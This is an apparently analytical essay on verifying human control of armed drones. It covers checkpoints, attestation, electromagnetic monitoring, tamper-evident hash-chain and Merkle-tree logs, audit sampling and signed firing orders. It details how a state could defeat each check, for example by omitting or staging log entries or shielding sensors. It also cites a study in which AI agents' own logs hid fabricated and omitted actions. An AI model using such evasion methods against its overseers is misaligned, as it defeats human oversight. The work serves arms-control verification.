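Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, states first agree which subsystems carry out the use of force and open them to inspectors as "verification zones". Everything else can stay closed, including the operating system, which states guard most closely. Inspectors assume that AI is running in these closed "quarantine zones". Engineers then separate the open zones from the closed ones with either an air gap or a checkpoint, a small program that every instruction to the weapon must pass through. The checkpoint identifies the sender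 of each instruction and blocks any sender that lacks permission. Only a human has permission to send the instruction "fire". The inspector reads only the checkpoint's code, which could be short and simple.

Mittelsteadt gives the example of a military drone that must not use force without a human. The fuel system is irrelevant to this rule, so it stays closed to inspection. The inspector opens the subsystem that deploys the weapon, checks that it contains no AI and traces where its instructions come from. The inspector can certify the drone if the instructions come only from an open zone that contains no AI and takes its commands from a person, but not if any come from a closed zone, because an AI there could be sending them.

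A real command to fire would arrive by radio, through a receiver and a decoding unit that most armed forces would want to keep closed. Taken literally, the scheme would reject a drone that received commands this way. To solve this, the operator's console could digitally sign the message "fire, target 12", and the checkpoint would test the signature with the console's public key. The closed subsystems could delay or lose the message, but they could not forge one. Each message would also need a serial number, because otherwise the closed software could store a genuine command and reuse it later.

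Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur checkpoint", which lets a navigation AI in a closed zone send target coordinates but not the instruction to fire. This is practical, but an operator might sign "fire" while looking at a tank, and the closed software might then supply the coordinates of a bus 300 metres away. The checkpoint would let the attack through because a human did give the command. Including the coordinates in the signed message would prevent this, but would also block a legitimate shot at a tank that has moved 50 metres since the operator signed. If the designers allow a 50-metre margin, the closed software decides what to hit within that circle.

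The scheme works better for a large drone that carries missiles than for a cheap one that flies into its target. Steering the cheap drone carries out the attack, so a verification zone would have to include its flight software. A zone around only the detonator would show that a person had armed it, but the crew might arm it at launch, before anyone has seen a target.

Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that engineers could not easily divide up many existing weapons in this way, that the checkpoint might slow a weapon down, and that openness could help hackers. States would probably have to introduce the design gradually, in new weapons. Mittelsteadt compares this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States took from 1997 to 2023 to destroy its stockpile.

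The scheme is still a good answer to the claim that inspectors need all the code, because a state could write a checkpoint that contains nothing secret and show it to anyone. States might not agree to this, since Turkey's statement in Geneva against sharing source code made no exception for short programs. A checkpoint on the drone also proves only that the command came from a particular console. A program on the ground could use the operator's key, so the console would need its own verification zone.

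### Code that changes after the inspector leaves

An inspection shows how a weapon works on the day of the visit, but its software can change afterwards. No army at war would agree to freeze the software, though that would be the simplest solution. A speaker quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts* describes programmers who rewrite software overnight to defeat a new threat. Axios' *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* (2025) likewise says that the side that updates its code faster will have the advantage in future conflicts.

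Inspectors could try to detect changes to the code, rather than prevent them, by comparing hashes of it from one visit to the next. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that would be attached to the weapon, hash its code from time to time and broadcast the result.

Permitted updates change the hash just as much as forbidden ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu produces a completely different hash, and so does removing the human decision point. If an army has 30 types of drone and updates each of them twice a week, inspectors would have 3,120 new versions to examine every year. Verification zones would help a great deal, because inspectors could hash only the checkpoint, which rarely needs to change, and ignore updates to everything else. A state might accept that in peacetime, but in war a drone that regularly broadcasts a hash would also reveal its location to the enemy.

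Mittelsteadt also considers letting inspectors keep a scrambled copy of the code that works like the original but that people cannot read. The US defence research agency DARPA estimated that experts could undo the best scrambling of the time in about a day.

Hashing can also fail if the drone computes the hash itself, because altered software could send the old, approved answer. Remote attestation is designed to prevent this. *EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted computer sending a challenge to the untrusted device, which computes a response, typically with a checksum of its own program. The trusted computer then compares this response with the one that a clean device would give. If the challenge contains a new random number that the device must include in the calculation, an old response will not match.

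A cheat can still get around this. Suppose the approved program takes up 40 megabytes and the drone has a 32-gigabyte memory card. The altered software can keep a clean copy of the approved program on the card and use it to compute every response correctly. The trusted computer therefore also has to check how the device did the calculation, which Sehatbakhsh and colleagues call the main challenge in attestation. It can time the response, because fetching the clean copy causes a small delay. Their own system uses the electromagnetic signals the device gives off while calculating.

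### Listening to the electronics

Mittelsteadt proposes using such signals to monitor weapons continuously. Every computer gives off weak electromagnetic waves, known as Van Eck radiation, whose pattern depends on the code it is running. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns after an inspection and raise an alarm if it detected an unfamiliar one. It would not need to read any code. A complex system's signals are too garbled to reveal its algorithms, which Mittelsteadt considers an advantage because it protects the state's secrets.

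The evidence comes from research on malicious software. *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019) recorded the signals of a device known to be clean and then looked for deviations in the monitored device. Mittelsteadt reports that this method detected malware more than 99% of the time and infers that inspectors could detect violations "beyond a reasonable doubt". A companion study by the same group caught every attack on a medical device that the researchers had built from two kinds of small computer board.

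These results may not carry over to weapons. A medical device repeats a few simple tasks, while a drone handles video, navigation and radio at once and flies past power lines and jammers. Mittelsteadt lists stray fields and ageing chips among the problems engineers would need to solve. Noise is difficult to deal with even in civilian devices, and is the subject of Miller's master's thesis, *Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis* (2022).

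A bigger problem is that the researchers were protecting a device from outsiders, whereas in arms control the suspect is the state that owns the device. The method needs recordings from a clean device, and that state would supply it. If the state's approved software already contains both modes, the recordings can include both as normal behavior. The state could also put a shield between the electronics and the sensor.

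The forbidden change might also be very small. Malware adds work for the processor, which helps a sensor detect it, but switching off a human decision point may mean only that the program skips one step. If engineers retrain a drone's image-recognition program to find different targets, the program does the same multiplications in the same order with different numbers, so its signals might hardly change.

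Even a monitor that worked as well on drones as on laboratory boards would cause disputes. Suppose it catches 99% of altered drones and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. One check of a fleet of 1,000 drones, 10 of them altered, would produce about ten correct alarms and ten false ones. Daily checks of an unaltered fleet that size would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year, so a government that had altered its drones could dismiss a real alarm as another false one. Mittelsteadt answers that an alarm can prompt another inspection without proving anything itself. That is reasonable in peacetime, when inspectors can reach the drone.

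### A chip that refuses

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss building the check into the hardware. A tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip and produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done. They mention drones that require a human in the loop as one possible use. Rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors gave different results, so neither side would have to trust the other's factory.

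If the guarantee processor only reports, a state could stop the reports at any time and break its commitment. Aarne and Petrie think such an arrangement might still be stable if each side wants proof from the other and can respond in kind when the proof stops. A more ambitious version would block forbidden software, even if the government that owned the drone later wanted to run it.

They call this idea "quite speculative" and list several unsolved problems. Somebody has to translate the commitment into a rule that a chip can test. A chip can check for a valid signature before the weapon fires, but not whether a person judged the target. Other states would have to confirm that engineers had installed the chip correctly, without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. And in a war, the owner might replace it with an unrestricted chip, which on a cheap drone could mean swapping one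 small board.

### Orders are as hidden as code

Even if nobody could alter the software, commanders could still change who decides. The improvised human decision point in the Patriot units in Iraq existed only because of an order, and commanders could have removed it with another order. An inspector who examined the launcher before and after that second order would have found the same hardware and the same code.

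The Lavender case is even harder. To an inspector examining the aircraft that carried out the bombings, the pilot's release button would have looked like an intact human decision point. According to the sources in that investigation, the army had given permission to adopt the machine's lists, a change that inspecting a weapon would not reveal.

Armed forces keep their rules of engagement, the orders that specify when they may use force, at least as secret as their software. An enemy who knew that drone crews must see a weapon before they fire would keep weapons hidden. The United States publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, but a directive does not show what a commander ordered on a particular day. Russia and China have published nothing equivalent, and NSCAI describes their processes as secret "if they exist at all".

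The best reply is that orders have to reach people, who may reveal them. Gubrud and Altmann would make it a legal duty for soldiers and citizens to report violations. Suppose 500 drone operators learn that their commanders have told them to approve every target without looking, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. Reporting therefore works well when the human role exists only on paper, since many people must know about it. It works much less well if the army removes the operators altogether, because fewer people need to know. If only 12 technicians know that the software is set to attack without approval, the chance falls to 11%.

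### What a test programme gives away

Gubrud and Altmann accept that converting a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They also consider it "virtually impossible" to prove that a program contains no autonomous option. But they argue that the switch is useful only if the autonomous mode works. Autonomous weapons powerful enough to matter in a war, such as swarms that attack ships or tanks, would need extensive development and testing in that mode. Work on that scale would be hard to hide, especially if a treaty had made it illegal.

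The argument is strong for swarms. If two hundred drones have to divide up targets among themselves, react to losses and avoid hitting the same tank twice, engineers will want to test them outdoors, where satellites can observe the tests.

This argument is weaker for a single drone that recognizes vehicles, because engineers can run the autonomous software in the background during ordinary remotely operated flights and compare its choices with the operator's. After a thousand such flights, they would know how often the software picks the wrong target, even though it had never fired a shot. To an outside observer, each flight would look like normal, permitted use.

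War also makes weapons tests harder to detect, because a test at the front looks like any other attack. Militaries are using the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as testing grounds for AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. When Altmann wrote in 2024, weapons that search an area and choose their own targets had perhaps seen some early use in Libya and Ukraine, and a ban could still have come before they spread. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* has since described autonomous weapons as causing daily casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. A state that has already tested its software in combat would not need a large new programme that observers could discover.

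Watching for tests may therefore give a general some warning that a rival is preparing a large autonomous swarm. It cannot show whether a person approved a particular strike on a truck, because a state that has finished its tests can use the weapon with or without human approval. An examiner needs a record from that strike to find out.

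## Tamper-evident engagement logs

Armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, according to Altmann. The attacking state keeps the recordings, so a government under suspicion could edit one, or film a new one, before showing it to an examiner.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way for a state to keep its recordings without being able to change them unnoticed. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some additions. It avoids the problem that defeats inspections, because nobody has to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode. Instead, as Gubrud explained in 2014, the state would show that an accountable person controlled each use of force. The drone with two settings could keep both, as long as every attack left good evidence of an operator.

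### What the console and the weapon store

The operator's console keeps the fuller record, which includes the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands the console received, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. A camera also films the controls and the operator's hands, because a stored command could have come from a program rather than a person. The recording of each engagement starts just before the operator selects the target and ends around the command to attack.

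The weapon also keeps a smaller record, including when it launched a missile or fired a gun. Altmann calls the stores on both sides "black boxes". They belong to the state, and at this stage nobody else sees their contents.

Beside each black box is a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are published so that any government can check what it does. The glass box on the console computes a hash of the recording and stores it with the time of the command, a pair that Gubrud and Altmann call a "use of force identifier". Immediately after the engagement, the console sends the identifier over the radio link to the glass box on the weapon, which stores it with the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's data.

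States would register all their remotely operated weapons with the treaty organization. Its inspectors would visit bases periodically, download the identifiers, and check that the glass boxes work and are properly installed. Altmann suggests that, for more frequent collection, consoles could send the identifiers to a national server, which the organization would read over a secure channel. The organization would hold only hashes and times, so someone who copied the whole database could learn when attacks happened but could not reconstruct any video.

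Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organization would choose some engagements and ask for the original recordings. It would hash each one and compare the result with the code it already held. Altmann chose this delay because watching attacks live could interfere with military operations and give an enemy useful information.

### One engagement from command to audit

Suppose drone number 417 is circling above a road on 12 March, in the setting that makes it wait for its operator.

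| Time | Event | What the system or the organization stores |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:38.0 | The operator marks a truck on the screen | Console: the video, the mark and the view of the operator's hands |
| 14:02:05.2 | The operator presses the fire control | Console glass box: this time and the recording's hash, 9c41… |
| 14:02:06.1 | The drone releases a missile | Weapon glass box: this time and a hash of the drone's data, 70be… |
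| 14:02:07.5 | The identifier reaches the drone | Weapon glass box: 9c41… and 14:02:05.2 |
| 20 April | Inspectors visit the base | Treaty organization: all the codes and times above |
| The following February | The organization asks for the recordings | Examiner: new hashes, to compare with 9c41… and 70be… |

If the hashes match, the file has not changed since the glass box stored its hash, and the examiner can watch the operator mark the truck and press the control.

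The time stamps show that the command came 0.9 seconds before the missile left. If the weapon's glass box had recorded the launch at 14:02:04.8 instead, the drone would have fired 0.4 seconds before the operator pressed anything, so the command could not have caused the shot. The order of the two times can therefore rule out a human command as the cause, but it cannot prove that the command was the cause. Suppose the drone is in its automatic setting and has already selected the truck. The console displays a warning that the drone will fire in three seconds, and the operator presses the control during the countdown. The log would show the command before the launch, even though the missile would have left anyway.

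This test needs two clocks that agree to within a fraction of a second. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, which is more than the gap in the example. Drones usually correct their clocks by satellite navigation, which an enemy may jam. The glass boxes could compare clocks over the radio link whenever they are in contact. Examiners would have to treat very small gaps as inconclusive.

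The identifier in the drone's glass box shows that the drone and this console were in contact. But the console sends it after the engagement, so its arrival does not prove that a command reached the drone before the shot. A stricter design would send a hash with the command, and the drone's glass box would have to store it before the missile could launch. That hash could cover only the recording up to the command. The 2013 version of the scheme ends the recording there, but Altmann's later version continues until shortly afterwards and would need a second hash for the last few seconds.

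### Why the state cannot quietly rewrite the list

In the example, 39 days pass between the attack and the inspectors' visit. A state that opened the glass box during that time could replace a recording and its hash together, or delete the entry. Seals and inspections make this harder, but a better remedy from computer science is to make each entry depend on all the earlier ones.

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced the hash chain, in which each new link is a hash of the previous link together with the new entry. Haber and Stornetta wanted to certify when a file was created or last changed, without the time-stamping service needing to see the file and without anyone being able to give it a false date, even with the service's help.

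In a toy hash chain, each link is calculated by multiplying the previous link by 7, adding the code of the new entry, and keeping the remainder after division by 101. Starting from 0, three engagements with the codes 12, 45 and 30 give the links 12, 28 and 24. If the state deletes the second engagement, the last link becomes 13 (7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 13). Anyone who wrote down the 24 can tell that the list has changed. In this toy version, a cheat could easily find a false entry that brings the last link back to 24, but nobody knows how to do that with a real hash function.

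Someone outside the state must hold a copy of the latest link, since otherwise the state could recompute the whole chain. The company Surety has used this method since 1995 and printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Once thousands of readers have the paper, the company can't change its earlier records without being noticed. A treaty organization could publish its latest link in the same way, so member states would not have to trust its staff. If each console also sent the organization its newest link every hour, a state would have one hour to rewrite an entry instead of 39 days.

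Chains are slow to check because an examiner must recompute every link after an old entry to confirm it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) bases its log on a Merkle tree, an older structure that greatly shortens this work. For eight records, the computer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), and repeats the pairing until one code remains at the top. The treaty organization needs to hold only that top code.

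To show that record 3 is in the log, the state hands over the record and three hashes: the one for record 4, the one for records 1 and 2 together, and the one for records 5 to 8 together. The examiner hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and arrives at the top code. If record 3 were false, the result would be a different code. Each additional hash doubles the number of records the log can hold, so three hashes are enough for eight records and 20 are enough for a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach got a proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain.

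They were also concerned about an owner who keeps two versions of a log and shows a different one to each auditor. A state might show inspectors one log in April and a different one in October, after a dispute has made some April entries embarrassing. In their design, the auditor keeps the top code from April and demands a short proof that the October log contains every April entry. The design also lets the owner delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was removed, which might appeal to armed forces that don't want to store combat footage forever.

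Tamper-evident logging needs little computing power. In 2009, a prototype log handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. At that speed it could have logged all 13,000 targets from the first month of the Iran war in about seven seconds, although hashing the accompanying videos would take longer.

### How many records to examine

A tamper-evident log works only if somebody examines it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an owner can safely falsify an entry if they know nobody will ever check it. The 2013 proposal would have opened records only when there was reason for suspicion. Gubrud later added a possible quota of random inspections, and Altmann would allow both random inspections and those prompted by suspicion.

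Suppose that 5% of a state's engagements had no human decision, and the organization examines 60 records chosen at random. The chance that all 60 are clean is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the organization has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one violation. The number of records it needs depends mainly on how common violations are:

| Share of engagements without a human decision | Records needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
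|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of sixty records works about as well for 100,000 engagements as for 1,000, so a small staff could audit the log of a large war. The organization would have to draw its sample after the state had deposited the hashes. Otherwise, the state could prepare the chosen records with special care.

Random audits can reveal a change across a whole fleet, but they are unlikely to help a family that wants to know about one attack. If one engagement out of 10,000 lacked a human decision, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it.

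Other evidence can help examiners choose which records to check. Altmann suggests looking at cases where weapons reacted faster than people plausibly could, and at swarms that split into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) writes that sensors near the battlefield might measure such reaction times, but warns that drones following pre-programmed routes can also look coordinated. If such clues led examiners to a group of engagements in which 30% were violations, checking nine records at random would give them a 96% chance of finding at least one violation.

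All these figures hold only if every engagement is in the log and examiners can recognize every violation from its record. If they can recognize only one violation in five, the effective violation rate falls to 1%, and the chance of finding a violation in the 60 records drops from 95% to 45%. Omission is a worse problem, because if a state carries out 1,000 engagements, 50 of them without a human decision, and leaves those 50 out of the log, examiners could read all 950 remaining records and find nothing. The state could then cite the audit as proof of good behaviour.

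Records can also be unreadable for innocent reasons, such as a failed camera or a damaged file. If this affects one record in a hundred, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of containing at least one. The organization would need a rule, agreed beforehand, for how many unreadable records it will tolerate.

### A sealed record can still be false

A hash shows that a file has not changed since the glass box stored the hash, but not that the file was true at that moment. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge this limit in their own system, designed for records such as those of banks and other companies. They do not trust the computer that keeps the log, but they trust the machines that send events to it, at least while those machines are adding an entry. A malicious sender could, in their words, "insert garbage". In the weapons scheme, the events come from the console, which belongs to the state being examined.

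Gubrud and Altmann write that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. A state might try to forge it by feeding the console video from a simulator, or by filming an operator who presses the control for an attack that software has already chosen.

Keeping records on both the drone and the console helps against simulated video. The drone's glass box holds a hash of the drone's own data, which could include its camera images. If details such as the road, shadows or truck differ between those images and the console's video, one of the two records is false. To fake an engagement, the state would have to make both records consistent with each other and with anything a satellite or bystander might have seen. The glass box could also show a new random number on the console, in view of the camera, during each engagement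 to prevent the reuse of old footage of an operator's hands.

None of this would expose an operator who sits at the console during the battle and presses the control on cue. The recording would be authentic, and it might resemble the 20-second approvals that sources described in the Lavender case. However, an army that staged its records this way would need an operator for every attack and would have to wait for that operator each time, so it would gain little of the speed or staff savings that make autonomous weapons attractive.

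That deterrent depends on the deadline for depositing the hash. If a state has weeks, a small team can stage a thousand recordings after the battle, working from a list of what the drones did. If the hash must reach the treaty organization within a minute of the shot, the team has to stage each recording during the fighting. A short deadline therefore does more to prevent false records than any improvement to the hash function, but it requires a working connection from the front to a server abroad.

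### Attacks that never enter the log

If an engagement is left out of a log, the log's hash chain remains intact. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which concerns AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them because it was consistent with the false entries, while a second log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

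The same work proves that outside copies of the hashes don't solve this problem either. If a system leaves a forbidden action out of its log, the signed entries and the outside copy stay the same and still pass every test. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents keep, likewise does not accept a chain that a system signs over its own record alone. It requires something the system did not write, such as a record by a second writer.

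A glass box that detects shots by itself is the closest thing weapons have to a second writer of the log. Gubrud and Altmann leave open whether the box on the weapon would sense a launch independently, receive a signal from the weapon, or do both. Only an independent sensor guards against omitted shots, since a state that wanted to hide a shot could program the weapon not to send the signal. A switch on the missile rail or a sensor for the jolt of the launch might be enough. The box could then number each shot in sequence, so that inspectors who found numbers 57 and 59 would ask about 58. They would still need seals to show that nobody had disabled the sensor.

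Ammunition accounts offer a way to check an engagement log without relying on the device that records it. Suppose a unit received 500 missiles, has 180 left and sent 12 back as faulty. It should have fired 308. If its log contains 290 launches, 18 missiles need an explanation. The unit might say that enemy artillery destroyed them in a depot, which would be hard to disprove. The method is also weak for cheap drones that destroy themselves in the attack, because militaries use them in huge quantities. According to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. A 1% error in accounting for a million drones would leave 10,000 unexplained, enough for a substantial secret campaign.

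A state could also keep unregistered drones. They would have no glass box, so serial numbers could not reveal them. The best way to detect them is probably to examine wreckage. An opponent who shoots down an armed drone would only need to check for a glass box, because a weapon without one already breaks the rules. That is much easier than working out from the software whether the drone was flying autonomously. But the opponent might have removed the box, or assembled the drone to frame the other side. Kallenborn mentions organizations such as Conflict Armament Research that trace components back to their makers. Their work could show which country's factory a drone came from, but not who removed the box. Some military drones also self-destruct to keep investigators from learning anything.

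Consoles will be lost as well, because command posts are targets. If a console has already sent its hashes to a national server, the organization knows that a recording existed, but the state can no longer produce it. Punishing every loss would penalize the side that is bombarded more, but excusing every loss would encourage states to lose incriminating recordings on purpose. States could report losses before the organization draws its sample, so that they couldn't lose a recording in response to a request. They could also store copies in two places. In the example with 1,000 engagements, though, a state could hide every violation by reporting just 50 recordings as lost, and a 5% loss rate would be believable in a major war.

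### Jammed links and weapons that do not come back

The scheme relies on a radio link when an enemy is most likely to be jamming it. If jamming starts just after the operator's command, the drone may still hit the truck, but the identifier never reaches the drone's glass box. Except for the record on the console, the log then looks much as it would if the drone had attacked without a command.

A drone that returns to base can deliver its records later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design for enforcing legal rules inside autonomous systems, in which a drone checks each manoeuvre against stored rules, with or without a communications link, and sends back its records when contact resumes. Its example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

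It would also help to have a rule for what a weapon may do once it loses contact, like the one in Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Senate. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could not attack a target unless an authorized operator had already selected it. An examiner would therefore look for a command time-stamped before the weapon lost contact. If the drone's glass box shows that contact ended at 14:02 and that the first command arrived at 14:10, a shot at 14:05 is a violation. Examiners could also compare units. If one brigade is missing 30% of its identifiers and its neighbour, facing the same jammers, is missing 5%, the first brigade's records deserve a closer look.

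A drone that crashes into its target destroys its glass box. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack and that the station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the data, but both records then come from one machine that the state controls, so neither can serve as an independent check on the other. The drone also can't transmit the moment of impact, which makes comparing time stamps a weaker check.

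Drones that trail an optical fibre suit this procedure better because jamming cannot interrupt their video, so the recording can continue almost to impact. The worst case is a radio-controlled drone that loses its link to jamming and then destroys itself, because the only record left is on the console and ends when the jamming begins. The scheme can then show that an operator chose a target before contact was lost, but not that the drone hit that target.

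### From a diagram to a working system

Altmann considers the technology easy and the extra cost negligible, because the software exists and armed forces already make the recordings. That seems right for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions. It is less convincing for a weapon that flies once, because each attack would use up a glass box. Keeping the box at the console would avoid this, but then there would be no record on the weapon.

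Altmann also lists the remaining work. Engineers need to develop the glass boxes, the algorithms and the transmission of codes, and test them in simulations. Rules are needed for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. Researchers should systematically study ways of cheating and how to counter them. Later trials on real hardware would need governments to cooperate, as some have done in joint projects on verifying nuclear disarmament. No public trial of a glass box on a weapon seems to have taken place so far.

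A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than a person can react, so Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such automatic defences from a ban if a human supervises them. The gun's log would not contain a human command for each shot, but it could still record who switched the system to automatic, when, and what it then fired at. That record would show if a system registered as a missile defence had attacked a truck.

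States could try part of the scheme without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A government accused of an attack like the one on the school in Minab could then release its record and show that nobody had altered it since the hash was deposited.

National law may require such recordings before any treaty does. In June 2026 several US senators introduced bills on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after the attack, though it qualifies this with "to the maximum extent practicable". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require logging and record retention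 before the Pentagon deploys AI for high-consequence uses, which include recommending targets for lethal attacks. In this respect the Gillibrand bill goes further than the glass-box scheme, which records only uncrewed weapons and so would miss software like Lavender when crewed aircraft drop the bombs.

Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar record-keeping requirement into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Liang described its path through Congress as uncertain. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, which President Trump had ordered on 5 June to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

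Schiff's U.S. Senate bill comes closest to requiring a tamper-evident log. It calls for protection against tampering and for "secure logging to enable traceability"; the experts in Geneva dropped traceability from their text. The records would also have to cover the actions of a "designated commander", whom the Pentagon would hold accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. But the bill opens the systems' data to Pentagon staff with the required security clearance, and none of the three bills' logging provisions requires a hash or a copy outside the American government.

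## Authenticated records of who gave the order

An authorization record is a signed statement of who approved which use of force, when and within what limits. The commander signs it before the drone fires, so an examiner can later compare what the drone did with what the commander had allowed. Examiners need this record because an engagement log can show that somebody pressed the fire control at 14:02:05, but not whether that person had the authority to approve the strike or what limits their superiors had set.

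A signature protects only what is in the message. If a commander signs the single word "approved", the army can attach that approval to any attack it likes. The order therefore has to contain every detail that someone might later dispute. For drone 417 and the truck on 12 March, it might look like this:

| Item | Content of the order | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Key number 7731 | Nobody could tell who approved the strike |
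| Role | Strike commander, sector 4 | A clerk with a valid key could order an attack |
| Weapon | Drone 417 | A second drone could use the same approval |
| Target | Truck within 50 metres of a stated position | The drone could hit a different vehicle |
| Time limit | 14:01:50 to 14:06:50 | The army could use a morning approval in the evening |
| Engagements permitted | 1 | One approval could cover ten attacks |
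| Information shown | Hash of the video and map on the commander's screen | The army could later claim that the commander had seen better pictures |
| Serial number | 93 | Somebody could record the order and send it again |

To sign the order, the commander plugs in a small device whose chip holds the secret signing key. The chip computes the signature itself, so the key never leaves it. The operator's console passes the signed order to the drone, which already carries a list, signed by headquarters, of commanders' public keys and powers. The drone checks that the signature is valid, that key 7731 may order strikes in sector 4, that the order names drone 417 and is still in date, and that order 93 has not been used before. It also compares the truck's position with the one in the order. If any check fails, the drone does not release the missile. Otherwise, when the operator presses the fire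 control, the drone releases the missile, marks the order as used and stores a copy.

It would also help to record whether the commander approved this particular truck as a target or only set limits for the drone. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for AI programs that act on people's behalf, has a separate mark for each case. One means the program is acting within limits a human signed earlier, and the other means a human approved the specific action. To use the second mark, the program must attach the human's signature over that action. Using the same two marks for weapons would prevent a state from presenting the launch of a Harpy, which finds radars to attack on its own, as approval of each strike.

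### Recording an approval and enforcing it

A weapon can be built to record any authorization it receives but fire with or without one, or to fire only when authorized. If a fault loses one authorization in a thousand, a weapon that only records them leaves one gap in the army's files per thousand strikes. A weapon that requires them fails to carry out one strike in a thousand, possibly while its crew is under attack. Armies will probably accept recording much more readily. But requiring authorization stops an unapproved attack, while recording only leaves a gap in the files, which the army can blame on the fault.

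Enforcement might also have saved the F-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the launcher would not have fired without a signed order naming its target.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends several of these checks to prevent accidents. Each weapon should have its own identifier and respond only to arming and firing commands that contain it. Arming and firing should require two separate messages in the right order, each from a separate action, and neither should come from the launching platform. Designers should consider making safety-critical commands valid only for a set time. The guide does not dictate designs, and programmes can depart from it if they justify doing so.

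Command authentication is looser on cheaper drones. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, part of the manual for a free and widely used drone autopilot, describes how a drone can reject commands that lack a valid signature. One setting controls this feature, and it is off by default. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (March 2026), a public vulnerability notice, rated the lack of required authentication as critical because anyone with access to an unsigned command link can send the drone any message. An army can turn signing on, but, as with any other setting, it can turn it off again after an inspection.

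### Locks on nuclear weapons

Engineers have worked on enforcement longest in the field of nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, including some on aircraft with foreign pilots. President Kennedy halted further shipments until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a library of declassified documents. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) then committed the government to fit "permissive links", now called permissive action links, to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The first links for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles were electromechanical locks that needed a preset number before the weapon would work. As a stopgap, some bombs got a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug.

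A memo attached to the order, by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims in order of difficulty:

1. To stop a lone "psychotic" from using a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
4. To make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

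Wiesner thought the available locks would protect well against a lone psychotic and deter unauthorized use by troops. Meeting the fourth aim required weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. Later locks disable the weapon after an attempted bypass or too many wrong codes.

Two other safeguards work alongside the locks. Under the two-person rule, nobody can carry out a critical step alone. In the control centre for Minuteman missiles, for example, two officers must turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach. Coded launch messages protect against impostors. The crew compares characters in the message with a sealed code from a safe, and a match shows that the sender had access to the authentication codes. The sealed code is separate from the one that unlocks the weapon.

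Together these measures give a president good reason to believe that nobody will launch without orders. They give a foreign government very little assurance, because they protect the weapons' owner from its own troops, its allies and thieves, and the foreign government distrusts the owner itself. The owner employs both officers in the control centre and could connect a computer to both key switches.

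The owner also decides who gets the codes. Wiesner assured Kennedy that headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to use as it had been without a lock, and an outside observer could not tell that the combination had been released. According to the military writer Wes O'Donnell, the former launch officer Bruce Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes for all Minuteman missiles to eight zeroes to save time. The Air Force has denied Blair's claim.

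Another problem with using the codes as evidence is that a crew that can check a secret code can also produce it. The United States therefore could not let a foreign inspector check a launch code without giving the inspector the means to forge an order. Signed commands on PX4 drones have the same problem. The ground station and the drone hold the same secret key, so the drone could sign a command to itself. The PX4 project warns that a signature shows only that a message came from some device with the key.

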